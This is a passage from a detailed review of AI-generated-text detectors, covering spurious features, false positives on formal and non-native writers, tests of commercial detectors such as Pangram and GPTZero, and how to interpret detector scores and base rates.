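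Fine-tuning may itself have made the detector depend on its training set. On COLING texts similar to the training data, the fine-tuned Gemma detector had an F1 of 0.98, and a classifier using features of the original Gemma had 0.91. On COLING's separate test set, the detector's F1 fell to 0.75, while the classifier's was 0.92.

### What should count as a spurious feature

An earlier study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found a single feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation, because the generated texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The paper calls the feature spurious. Dugan and colleagues attribute to the paper the stricter position that detectors should use no formatting features at all, which they doubt. They see a good argument for using a formatting quirk that appears consistently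 in generated text across contexts.

Some formatting does come from the models, so bold headings and dashes can be characteristic of a chatbot, just as the word "thorough" can. In *SurfacePrint* (2026), Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on 97 features of punctuation, spacing and markup, and tested it on text from 17 language models. Its average AUROC was 0.983, or 0.889 after they removed every space and line break. With the spacing also removed, the average AUROC across five model families was 0.771 for the base models and 0.917 for their post-trained versions. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces chatbots' frequent use of long dashes to Markdown, a simple markup language, in their training data.

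But the SurfacePrint figures may still include some artifacts. The human texts came from Stack Exchange and Reddit and the generated ones straight from the models, so the drop from 0.983 to 0.889 could partly reflect how the websites' posts were stored. The habits also differ between models. A classifier trained on Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.969 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.301 on OPT-IML, an older model, which means it usually rated human text as more likely to be generated than OPT-IML's text. A single model's habits also depend on the request. Long dashes appeared in 0.3% of Zhou and Zhan's factual generated posts and in 21.3% of the same posts after a rewrite in a more emotional tone.

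Voznyuk and Grabovoy warn that genuine differences in style between human and machine writing can also reverse. They cite Gao and colleagues, who attribute their reversed scores to the variety of the text. Many zero-shot detectors assume that people write more varied prose than machines, but a model imitating a particular author can produce the more varied text.

So whether a feature is formatting or wording does not determine whether it is spurious. The test is whether the feature still works on texts collected another way and written by a different model. For example, Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma as a detector on Llama's peer reviews. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught all of Llama's other reviews but only 34% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. A classifier using features from Gemma before fine-tuning caught 94% of Gemini's, so some cues in the same reviews were common to Llama and Gemini.

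A feature that passes this test can still be useless in some settings. Bold headings are good evidence of machine writing on a website that receives chatbot answers with their original formatting. But they disappear when a student pastes a chatbot answer into a plain text box, and a student who drafts in Markdown may produce them without AI.

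## Predictable prose and the human writers who get flagged

If detectors respond to how predictable a text is, we would expect them to flag the work of people who write predictably, such as careful essayists or language learners with a small vocabulary. In tests on unaltered human writing, results vary widely between detectors.

### The 2023 study of learners' essays

The best-known evidence is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023), reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as generated and hardly any of the American ones. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had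 lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

The two groups of essays differ in topic and in the writers' ages as well as in language background, so the comparison alone can't show which difference mattered. Liang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT edit the essays. After it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. After it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged far more. ChatGPT had edited both sets, but the flags fell in one and rose in the other, so the detectors were responding to vocabulary more than to authorship.

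Detector companies say this no longer happens. Turnitin found slightly too many false positives on submissions under 300 words and made 300 words its minimum. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only below that length. Pangram reports no false positives on Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays and says its training data include non-native English. Both companies were testing their own products, and the TOEFL essays had been public since 2023, so Pangram's training data may include them.

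*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* provides a stronger test, using 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants had ChatGPT, and the researchers found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. However, these applicants probably write better English than the average TOEFL taker, and GPTZero gave the researchers free access.

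In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Bias against international applicants is unlikely to explain this gap, because the same detector produced no such gap in earlier cycles, when nobody could have used a chatbot.

### A predictability direction inside the encoder

Smirnov's *Amplifying, Not Learning* explains false positives as a by-product of how detectors generalise. The explanation starts with an encoder, usually ELECTRA (a relative of RoBERTa), before it has been trained to detect generated text.

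1. Run generated texts and human texts through the encoder, which turns each into a long list of numbers. The human texts are answers to questions from the HC3 collection.
2. Average the lists within each group and subtract the human average from the generated one. The result is a direction in the encoder's space that points from human towards generated text.
3. Using the human texts alone, find the direction along which text becomes more predictable to a separate language model.
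4. Compare the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Smirnov got about 0.79.

So an encoder that was never trained to detect generated text already places it on roughly the same side as predictable human text. Smirnov calls this direction of predictability the typicality axis.

An example with two numbers per text shows how to split a text into the part that lies along the direction from human to generated writing and the part that doesn't. If the human average is (1, 2) and the generated average is (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text at (3, 5) has position 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 along that direction, closer to the generated average (7.2) than to the human one (2.2). Subtracting 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 5) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), the part that the direction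 does not capture.

Smirnov splits a trained detector in the same way, into an inherited part, which lies along the direction the encoder had before training, and a residual, which is whatever training added at right angles to it. On text from generators that were not in the training data, the inherited part alone had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, the residual had 0.55 to 0.60, and the whole detector had 0.84. A simple classifier on the untrained encoder reached 0.752, about 76% of the way from chance to the 0.831 of a fully trained detector. Training therefore seems mostly to amplify a sensitivity the encoder already had, and what it adds works mainly on familiar generators.

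Smirnov also reports that a classifier on the untrained encoder reached 0.893 with 25 labelled examples of each class, which was higher than the fully trained detector. The classifier had an advantage in that comparison, because its examples appear to come from the new setting. Without them, it scored lower than the fully trained detector on every architecture tested.

The same direction leads to false positives on human writing. Smirnov's ELECTRA detector gave a median score of 0.995 to 600 formal essays by native speakers and 0.105 to 90 texts generated at a high temperature. The lengths were similar, so length doesn't explain why the detector was more confident that a machine had written the human essays.

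### Changing how predictable a text is

A shared direction could be a coincidence, so Smirnov tested whether predictability itself changes detectors' verdicts. One test matched human and generated texts by their position on the typicality axis. The detector's AUROC then fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on unfamiliar generators, close to chance, but stayed at 0.99 on New York Times articles, which were part of its training data.

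This test is less decisive than it looks from the numbers. It selects texts without changing them, and the typicality axis lies close to the direction that separates generated from human text, so matching texts on typicality also removes much of their difference along that direction. When Smirnov instead matched the texts on perplexity under an outside language model, the AUROC was still 0.83. Predictability in the ordinary sense therefore explains little of the detector's success on new generators. Smirnov replies that outside perplexity is only a rough stand-in for what the encoder represents. That may be right, but it makes "typicality" harder to check independently.

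When Smirnov raised a generator's sampling temperature, 86 of 100 texts that the detector had caught passed as human. In a separate comparison of 102 texts, typicality affected three detectors' scores 2.6 to 8.6 times as strongly as formality did. Light grammar correction of essays by non-native speakers raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the effect on prose that was already fluent. Correcting newspaper text that was already clean barely changed its score, so editing alone doesn't explain the rise.

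The grammar result seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, whose edits to learners' essays reduced the number of flags, but the two kinds of edit probably had opposite effects on predictability. Correcting an error replaces an unlikely word with the expected one, whereas enriching the vocabulary replaces common words with rarer ones. Learners' limited vocabulary may therefore make their essays more likely to be flagged, with their mistakes partly offsetting this effect.

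Unusual text passes for human only up to a point. Text sampled at a very high temperature was labeled "generated", and so was heavily corrupted text, which is evidence against the idea that detectors label text "human" by default.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tests editing on a much larger scale. It compares 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with versions corrected by professional editors at a company where one of the paper's authors works. The editors could use software to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of six detectors flagged, out of the 13 open detectors tested.

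| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DivEye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Each document has the same author and content in both versions, so the changes in these rates are responses to style. Fast-DetectGPT moved in the direction Smirnov's account predicts, but MAGE and RADAR, which are trained classifiers, moved the other way. Another table in the paper lists MAGE's fall as 13 points instead of 9, but the direction is the same. MAGE's scores also changed more when the editing was heavier. Professional editors do more than correct grammar, so their edits may not have made the texts more typical. Still, the result suggests that trained detectors don't all respond to polish in the same way.

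Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so their figures don't measure bias against non-native writers. They do show that a false positive rate means little unless the detector is named. Four scores based on raw token probabilities flagged over 99% of the human documents, while Binoculars flagged almost none of the same documents. With rates this extreme, the default threshold is probably wrong for academic prose.

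### Which writers the open detectors flag

Smirnov ranks the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged differently from Liang and colleagues. Smirnov measured false positives across several kinds of human writing, using an ELECTRA detector with its threshold set to catch 90% of familiar generated text.

| Human writing | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Formal essays by native speakers | 8.0% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 7.1% |
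| New York Times articles | 0.8% |
| Reddit explanations | 0.5% |
| Non-native exam essays, African American English, and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) | about 0.1% |

Native speakers who wrote formal essays were flagged most often, and non-native speakers were flagged at close to the lowest rate. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. At its default setting, an ELECTRA detector flagged 70% of the formal essays, 47% of the Hinglish texts and 34% of the newspaper articles. In a test with the threshold set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar generators, ELECTRA also flagged 46% of non-native writers' exam essays, while fairness-aware classifiers built on RoBERTa and DeBERTa flagged at most 13%.

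The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which literature review sections of academic papers were also especially prone to false positives, presumably because their style is formal and formulaic.

The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. To test the common complaint that detectors flag autistic people's writing more often, Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums with a similar style. When they cut the posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjusting for features such as perplexity and sentence length, the odds of a flag on these shortened posts were about 50% higher for the autism forums. But posting in an autism forum is only a rough indicator that someone is autistic, and some posts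 date from after ChatGPT's release.

Predictability doesn't explain this gap. The detector flagged low-perplexity posts more often, as the typicality view predicts, but the posts from autism forums had slightly higher average perplexity than the others. The detector must have responded to something else in them, or to a difference between the forums unrelated to autism.

### Whether catching new models means flagging formal writers

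Smirnov claims more than that detectors are sometimes unfair. If the same direction helps a detector catch unfamiliar generators and makes it flag formal writers, no adjustment can stop it from flagging those writers without making it worse at catching those generators.

The main evidence is a test on generators and human writers that the detector was not trained on. To catch 90% of the generated texts, an ELECTRA detector needed a threshold so low that it also flagged 69% of formal human writing from another collection. In similar tests, RoBERTa flagged 76% and DeBERTa 45%. The false positive rate was much lower, about 13%, when the human and generated texts came from the same domain. A teacher whose detector was trained on similar essays is closer to the same-domain case.

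Smirnov tried six kinds of remedy on three encoders, and none worked. Some, such as deleting the typicality direction from the detector's representation, preserved detection of new generators but left most of the false positives or moved them to other writers. Others penalised the detector during training when its scores followed predictability. The penalty did not help formal writers, and it cut ELECTRA's AUROC on other models' text from 0.94 to 0.21, which means the detector usually ranked human and machine text the wrong way round.

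A survey of 56 publicly available or otherwise deployed detectors also suggests a trade-off, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and success on new generators. But Smirnov's plot leaves out 20 detectors that were poor at both, which makes any trade-off look steeper. Even with those detectors included, none did well on both, though one came very close to Smirnov's cut-off.

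The theoretical part applies Garland's formula to formal writers as a group. If a detector judges texts only by their position on the typicality axis, its false positive rate for these writers is at least its recall minus the distance between their writing and generated text along that axis.

The result assumes that the detector's classification of human text depends on that one axis. Smirnov's measurements support this assumption best on familiar data, where a single direction reproduced nearly all of a detector's performance. But the large harm to formal writers appears only on unfamiliar data, where detection needed between three and ten directions and the assumption has the least support.

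Smirnov acknowledges several exceptions:

- Typicality is dominant but not the whole signal. Some difference between human and generated text remains after matching for perplexity, and a detector could in principle use it.
- The inherited direction on its own does not separate text by commercial models from 2025 from New York Times articles. Its AUROC there was between 0.25 and 0.50, so it tended to rate the journalists as more machine-like.
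- A larger detector, made by fine-tuning Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 61% of New York Times articles at its default threshold. Resetting the threshold cut this to 16% while the detector still caught 90% of generated texts, or to 5% at a recall of 80%.
- Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did not rate formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. Both restore part of the likelihood ratio's missing denominator. In exchange, at the same false positive rate, Binoculars caught 16% of text by unfamiliar generators and Smirnov's supervised method caught 97%.

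The remaining exception is training on human writing of the kind at risk of being flagged, which helps only the groups whose writing someone has collected and labelled. Training ELECTRA on labelled formal essays cut its false positive rate on such essays from 68% to 42% at the threshold for new generators. When Smirnov labelled only non-native essays, the rate for formal essays rose to 72%. With labelled examples from both groups, the rate was 50% for formal essays and 17% for non-native ones.

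Commercial companies do this on a large scale, through the hard negative mining that Emi and Spero describe. Smirnov's few dozen or few hundred extra examples are a much weaker version of the same idea. If the companies' products flag few formal writers, that would show that the false flags Smirnov's mechanism predicts can be avoided in practice, though it would not refute the mechanism.

### Testing commercial detectors on older writing

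An argument over African writers led to one of the simplest tests. In August 2026, *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial*, in The Pan African Review, argued that people mistake human fluency for a machine's and that "very often, it is the machine that sounds like us". According to Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, the Pan African Review article's author, Timi Olagunju, held that detectors are biased against African writers because those writers learn to write careful, grammatical English.

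The blogger Cremieux responded by running Pangram on the magazine's archive. Whitcomb reports that Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024, some from 2024, and many more from 2025 and 2026. If careful African English triggered Pangram, it should have flagged some of the older articles too. Chatbot use is a more likely reason for the rise, though the magazine's contributors may have changed over those years.

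Others have run the same kind of check on different writing. Karr and colleagues scored 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with both Pangram and GPTZero. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran both detectors on 200 human texts from RAID, all from before 2022. Reagle (2026), in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, ran Pangram on reading responses by students in a university course. According to Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, Pangram tested its own detector on PERSUADE, a public collection of American school essays. VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, scanned 45 old books that had no digital edition.

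The last column of the table gives the highest false positive rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the texts were a random, independent sample.

| Human writing | Texts | Flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan African Review, before 2024 | 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| RAID, before 2022 | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Student reading responses, 2019–2022 | 278 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Scientific abstracts, 2013–2015 | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
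| Passages from 45 undigitised books | 8,029 | 0 | 0.04% |
| PERSUADE school essays | 25,996 | 0 | 0.01% |

Pangram labelled one book passage as AI and three as AI-assisted. VeryFinePrint traced all four to the AI program that had turned the scanned pages into text and had invented whole tables on blank pages. The tested passages come from only 45 books, so they are not independent, and the true upper limit on the false positive rate is higher than 0.04%.

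These rates are far below the 40% to 70% that open detectors reached on formal essays. Karr and colleagues found higher rates on abstracts from 2023 to 2025, of which Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Scores were higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, but that correlation pools human abstracts with versions a model had rewritten, so it doesn't show that Pangram penalises scholarly style. If style alone caused the 27%, Pangram should also have flagged about 20 of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it flagged none. Either theologians have started using chatbots, or scholarly prose has changed since then.

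### Whether the detectors had seen the texts before

Most of these texts were public, so a company might have trained its detector on them. A detector that had memorised them as human would pass the test however poorly it classified new writing. Bender raises this concern about the school essays, noting that perfect results usually indicate a flaw in the evaluation, such as test data that leaked into the training data.

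Zero flags among the 25,996 essays isn't suspicious in itself. At Pangram 4's reported false positive rate of 0.0041%, the expected number is about one, and the chance of none is roughly one in three. The essays could still have been in the training data, since the collection is public. So could RAID, the abstracts and the students' responses, which Reagle gathered from web pages that anyone could crawl.

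Cremieux asked Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, whether the company had trained on the magazine articles, and Spero said it had not. Nobody outside the company can confirm that. Texts that no company could have collected are better evidence. For example, Whitcomb ran Pangram on two science fiction novels, each about 35,000 words long, that Whitcomb had written years before ChatGPT and never published. Pangram flagged none of that text. The private admissions essays from before ChatGPT are the largest such set of formal writing by many different people.

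Memorisation therefore can't explain the low rates, at least not for fiction and applicants' essays. But these tests don't rule out a subtler shortcut. If a detector's human examples all predate chatbots, it might learn to associate features of older writing, such as the subjects and phrases of the time, with human authors. It would then pass every test on old texts and still flag people writing now. The synthetic mirrors in Pangram's training set reduce this risk, but they don't match every feature of a period.

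Recent human writing is the proper test, but few people can prove that they wrote something without a chatbot. Whitcomb's sample also included about 10,000 words of unpublished recent blog posts, which Pangram rated as human, but one person wrote them all. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) reports a contrary case. Pangram rated a passage of about 300 words from one of deBoer's essays as fully AI-written with high confidence, although deBoer says that no language model wrote or edited any of it. Pangram rated the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as fully human with high confidence, and it also rated pieces of the passage as human. The verdicts on the passage and the whole essay contradict each other. If deBoer's account is right, the first is a false positive on a passage long enough for Pangram to be reliable by its own standards.

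Pangram's figures also suggest that the risk of a false positive varies with the kind of writing, but doesn't closely follow how predictable the writing is. Pangram says in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that its detector does best on text that is longer, more creative and less formulaic. Its false positive rates are 0.009% for short stories and 0.07% for how-to articles, which fits the idea that predictable prose is riskier. But news articles, which it also calls formulaic, have the lowest rate of the three, at 0.001%. These differences are small in absolute terms.

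### Low false positives and missed new models

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero do not flag large amounts of human writing in essays, abstracts or fiction from before chatbots. These results rule out a simple version of the typicality view, in which any good detector must flag a lot of formal human writing. Smirnov's trade-off concerns detectors that must catch text from both familiar and unfamiliar models, so whether it applies to Pangram and GPTZero depends on how they handle unfamiliar models.

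Pangram's record on that point looks much as Smirnov would expect. The detector missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts until the company updated it, and it caught little base-model text. A detector with a strict threshold, frequent retraining and millions of human examples can keep its false positives low, but it misses some new kinds of generated text until the next update.

The chatbots that Desai and colleagues tested are a possible counterexample. Without any training as detectors, the best of them combined a very low false positive rate with high recall, which a detector that relies on typicality should not be able to do, according to Smirnov's account. Those chatbots are far larger than the models Smirnov tested, which had at most 8 billion parameters, and they may have learned how other chatbots write from their own training. Nobody has yet tested them on formal human essays alongside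 text from base models, which would show whether they avoid the trade-off between false positives and recall or have only seen more text from the machines they are detecting.

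## What a detector score can and cannot support

People who act on a detector's result usually see one large percentage, such as "98% AI". That number is normally not the probability that a machine wrote the text, though it is easy to read it that way. Converting it into that probability takes information the detector does not have.

### What the percentage measures

GPTZero and Pangram mean different things by the same percentage. GPTZero's help page, updated in October 2026, defines its figure as the model's confidence that the text as a whole belongs to one of three classes (AI, mixed or human). "100% AI" therefore means full confidence in that label, not that a machine wrote every sentence. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) defines the figure as the share of the document that contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, so 30% on a ten-page paper corresponds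 to about three pages. Pangram reports its confidence separately. GPTZero points out that without such a distinction, "50% AI" could mean either a 50% chance that the text is AI-generated or a text that is half generated. deBoer finds that many readers nevertheless take Pangram's "100% AI" to mean complete certainty.

NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference that screened submissions with Pangram 3.3.2, describes how that version calculates its percentage. Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains generated text. It flags windows with estimates above 0.75, and the percentage is the share of windows flagged. A paper whose windows all score 0.80 therefore gets 100%, as does one whose windows all score 0.99.

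The score depends heavily on the length of the windows. With the default length, 28.2% of the papers submitted to one NeurIPS track scored 100%. When the organisers cut the windows to about 100 words, only 2.2% did. Long windows can group human sentences with generated ones, but short windows miss generated text. Ten papers that ChatGPT wrote for the organisers averaged 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows.

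Pangram 4's score for a passage is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted", according to the company's documentation as reported by Utomo (2026) in *Pangram 4*. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.65, which is not the probability of any one label. A separate confidence rating of high, medium or low describes how strongly the model favours one labelling, and the documentation warns that this rating is "not a calibrated probability estimate".

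A score is calibrated if, among all texts that score 90%, nine in ten are machine-generated. A detector can give high scores without being calibrated. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book in late 2022. One detector labeled a passage machine-generated with 98.7% confidence.

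GPTZero comes closest to giving a calibrated figure. The company puts the detector's error rate below 2% when it is "highly confident", around 10% when it is "moderately confident", and at 14% or more when it is "uncertain". But the share of verdicts that are wrong depends on how many of the texts are generated. Suppose that 2% of highly confident AI verdicts are wrong in a collection where half the texts are generated. In a collection where only 1% are generated, about two-thirds of the same detector's highly confident AI verdicts would be wrong.

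### How many flags are correct

A detector wrongly flags more human texts when it checks more of them. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 95% of generated ones.

| Generated essays | False positive rate | Generated essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.5% | 950 | 45 | 95% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
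| 100 (1%) | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| 100 (1%) | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

If 1% of essays are generated and a detector catches all of them with a false positive rate of 0.5%, about a third of the flagged students wrote their own essays. Reading the 0.5% as the chance that a flagged student is innocent understates that chance by a factor of nearly 70.

The same calculation works with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

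Here a flag multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.005, or 190. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.9 to 1, which is the 66% in the table. If a teacher already had good reason to think an essay was as likely to be generated as not, the same flag would raise the chance to 99.5%. A flag therefore supports a much stronger conclusion when there is already reason for suspicion than when it comes from scanning everyone, so Utomo advises using the detector last.

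In *How does Pangram work?*, the detector company Pangram calls 98% accuracy "egregiously bad" for AI detection. If a detector misclassified 2% of human essays and 2% of generated ones, and 1% of all essays were generated, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

The best recent figures come from Desai and colleagues, who found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 fully human documents in their collection and caught 96.7% of the fully generated ones. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, if 1% of texts are generated, about 97% of flags would be correct, provided the texts resemble those in the collection.

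The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. Pangram's *Introducing AI assistance detection* reports that its detector labeled one in 15,000 human essays "fully AI-generated" and one in 700 "lightly AI-assisted". A teacher who acts on any label other than "fully human" faces a false positive rate of about 0.16%, 25 times the rate for the strongest label. Pangram's guide to scores suggests that even a score of 15% likely requires investigation where a school bans all AI use, so schools with the strictest rules in particular should not rely on the headline rate.

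*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found a similar effect on essays from before ChatGPT, where counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts and its less confident verdicts as flags raised the false positive rate per essay about tenfold. The paper also reports false positives by applicant, since an applicant with five essays has five chances of a false flag. At the strictest settings, GPTZero falsely flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram flagged 0.3%.

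### Setting the threshold by the tolerable error

The threshold that gives the largest gap between recall and false positives treats both mistakes as equally bad. A school may consider a false accusation much worse than a missed essay, while a website removing fake reviews may think the opposite. Jabarian and Imas's policy caps start instead from the error that the user can accept:

1. Decide the largest share of human texts that the detector may flag, for example 0.5%.
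2. Collect human texts like those to be checked.
3. Raise the threshold until the detector flags no more than that share. With 1,000 human essays, at most five may score above it.
4. Measure how many generated texts the detector still catches.

A cap on the share of human text wrongly flagged makes detectors comparable, because a score of 0.8 from one company need not mean the same as 0.8 from another. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, evidently because nearly all its scores for human text were close to 0 or 1. A user who chose 0.9 to be careful would have flagged just as many human passages as one who chose 0.1. With a cap of 0.5%, the user would have seen that none of these thresholds was strict enough.

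The cap on false positives needs to be stricter when fewer of the essays are generated. For 99% of flags to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate must be at most about 0.1% if 10% of the essays are generated, and about 0.01% if 1% are. A school can't check the 0.01% rate itself, because it would need to test about 30,000 human essays with no false flags to be reasonably sure of it.

Jabarian and Imas also suggest a strict cap on false positives for education because it would leave light help, such as grammar correction, mostly unflagged. This is a crude way to permit such help, since the high threshold it requires also leaves essays written entirely by a model unflagged if they score low.

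### When a measured error rate stops applying

All these calculations assume that the detector's error rates are known. But detectors appear to learn largely what separated human from machine writing in their training data, so a measured error rate holds only for texts like those in the test. One careful measurement would apply to every text if detectors had instead learned a general difference between human and machine writing.

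Pangram's own false positive rates vary with the type of text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry. If 1% of the texts are AI-generated and the detector catches 95% of them, 98% of flags on academic writing would be correct, but only 66% of flags on poems. The rate for academic writing put through Google Translate was 0.17%, but that is one text in 600, so the true rate could be several times higher. The company also warns of more false positives on bullet points, instructions, reference lists, templated writing and dense mathematics.

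Text that isn't part of the writing being tested can have the same effect. The admissions researchers removed headers, stray formatting and copies of the essay questions from the applications before scoring them. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which had been labeled AI.

A "human" verdict becomes weaker evidence when recall falls, as it can with a new model or after heavy rewriting. If half the abstracts in a set come from a model whose text the detector misses 66% of the time, as Pangram 3.2 did with GPT-5.4, an abstract that passes has a 40% chance of being generated.

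A detector's average false positive rate may not apply to every writer. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every writer has a one in 1,000 chance of a false flag on each text, or that the detector flags everything by one writer in 1,000. In the second case, checking more of that writer's essays would produce more flags but no more evidence of AI use. Utomo quotes a commenter who makes this point about testing ten works by one author, and notes that Pangram's published statistics do not address it.

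A second detector is a useful check on the first only if the two make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used an open version of Pangram to score web pages. The researchers considered adding the commercial Pangram 4 but decided that its errors were too closely related to the open version's for it to count as an independent check.

### A passage and the essay that contains it

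Pangram classified a 300-word section of deBoer's essay as AI and the whole 5,000-word essay as human, both with high confidence. The conflicting results came to light in July 2026, after someone accused deBoer of using AI. deBoer says he could also produce such reversals deliberately by placing generated text inside human text or human text inside generated text.

Much of this probably comes from how the text is divided into windows. A 300-word section submitted alone fills one window. Within the essay, the boundaries may fall elsewhere, so that each window combines part of the section with surrounding prose. Utomo explains that Pangram 4 still scores each passage in context, although it can now label runs as short as about two sentences. Las Vergnas saw labels on unchanged sentences shift with version 4.1.

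Some dependence on context is reasonable. If one person wrote the whole essay, the other 4,700 words are evidence about who wrote the section, and a detector should use them. But the same mechanism would also label as human a generated section pasted into a human essay, and a reader can't tell from the score which happened. deBoer's case does count against the confidence rating, because a detector with good reason for high confidence in a verdict should seldom reach the opposite verdict with equal confidence after seeing more text.

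The case also shows how much a detector's result depends on who selects the text. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 separate passages of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of such passages independently, an accuser who tests them all and publishes the worst result has about an 8% chance of finding at least one false flag, rather than 0.5%. At the rate of one in 15,000 that Pangram reports for its strongest label, the chance is only about 0.1%, but suspicious readers check many essays. Utomo recommends scanning the complete document once, which at least prevents the person scanning it from picking the passage that gives the result they want.

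### Estimating use across a collection

Detectors can give a good estimate of how much of a collection is generated even when many of their individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in the two directions partly cancel. If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for what remains:

generated share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, whose authors include Pangram's founders, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 9.1% of them as AI-generated or mixed. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 95% recall, the formula gives a true share of 9.5%. If the false positive rate were 5%, it would give 4.6%, so the estimate depends on how accurately the detector's error rates were measured.

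The researchers checked Pangram in two main ways. It flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. On a balanced sample of 1,000 articles, it agreed with GPTZero on 88.2% overall, on 98.4% of the articles Pangram called human and on 78.4% of those it called AI-generated.

Those agreement figures leave more uncertainty about a single article than about the share of AI-generated articles in the collection. If an editor confronted a reporter over an article that Pangram had flagged, there would be about a one in five chance that GPTZero classified it differently. If the same rates held across all 186,507 articles, GPTZero would remove about 1.1 percentage points from Pangram's AI-generated share and add about 1.5 points from other articles. Leaving aside the articles that Pangram labeled mixed, the share would rise only from 5.2% to about 5.6%.

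Agreement between two detectors does not prove that either is right. The paper has a disclaimer on its first page that it makes no definitive claim about the authorship of any article. But it also links to individual flagged articles as examples, which invites readers to treat the flags as proof of authorship.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Pangram 3.3 to score the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction, and kept the writers anonymous. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of its windows, and 20% of the books met that threshold. For evidence of the detector's accuracy, they relied on Pangram's own tests, with a false positive rate of 0.04%, and on outside audits. They checked their results by varying the cutoff themselves from 10% to 50%. The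 share of books classed as having substantial AI text fell from 24.9% to 15.0%, but at every cutoff these books' share of sales was smaller than their share of the books.

Moving the cutoff shows that the result does not depend on one arbitrary number, but it can't show whether the detector mistakes human-written genre fiction for AI text. The sales data are better evidence that it doesn't, because books classified as having substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023, when few people could have generated a novel. The study's "light" AI text group is less reliable because a book needs only one flagged window to be included. An 80,000-word novel has about 270 windows, and if each had an independent 0.04% chance of a false flag, about one human-written novel in ten would be put in that group. Errors at that rate would almost never flag more than 25% of a novel.

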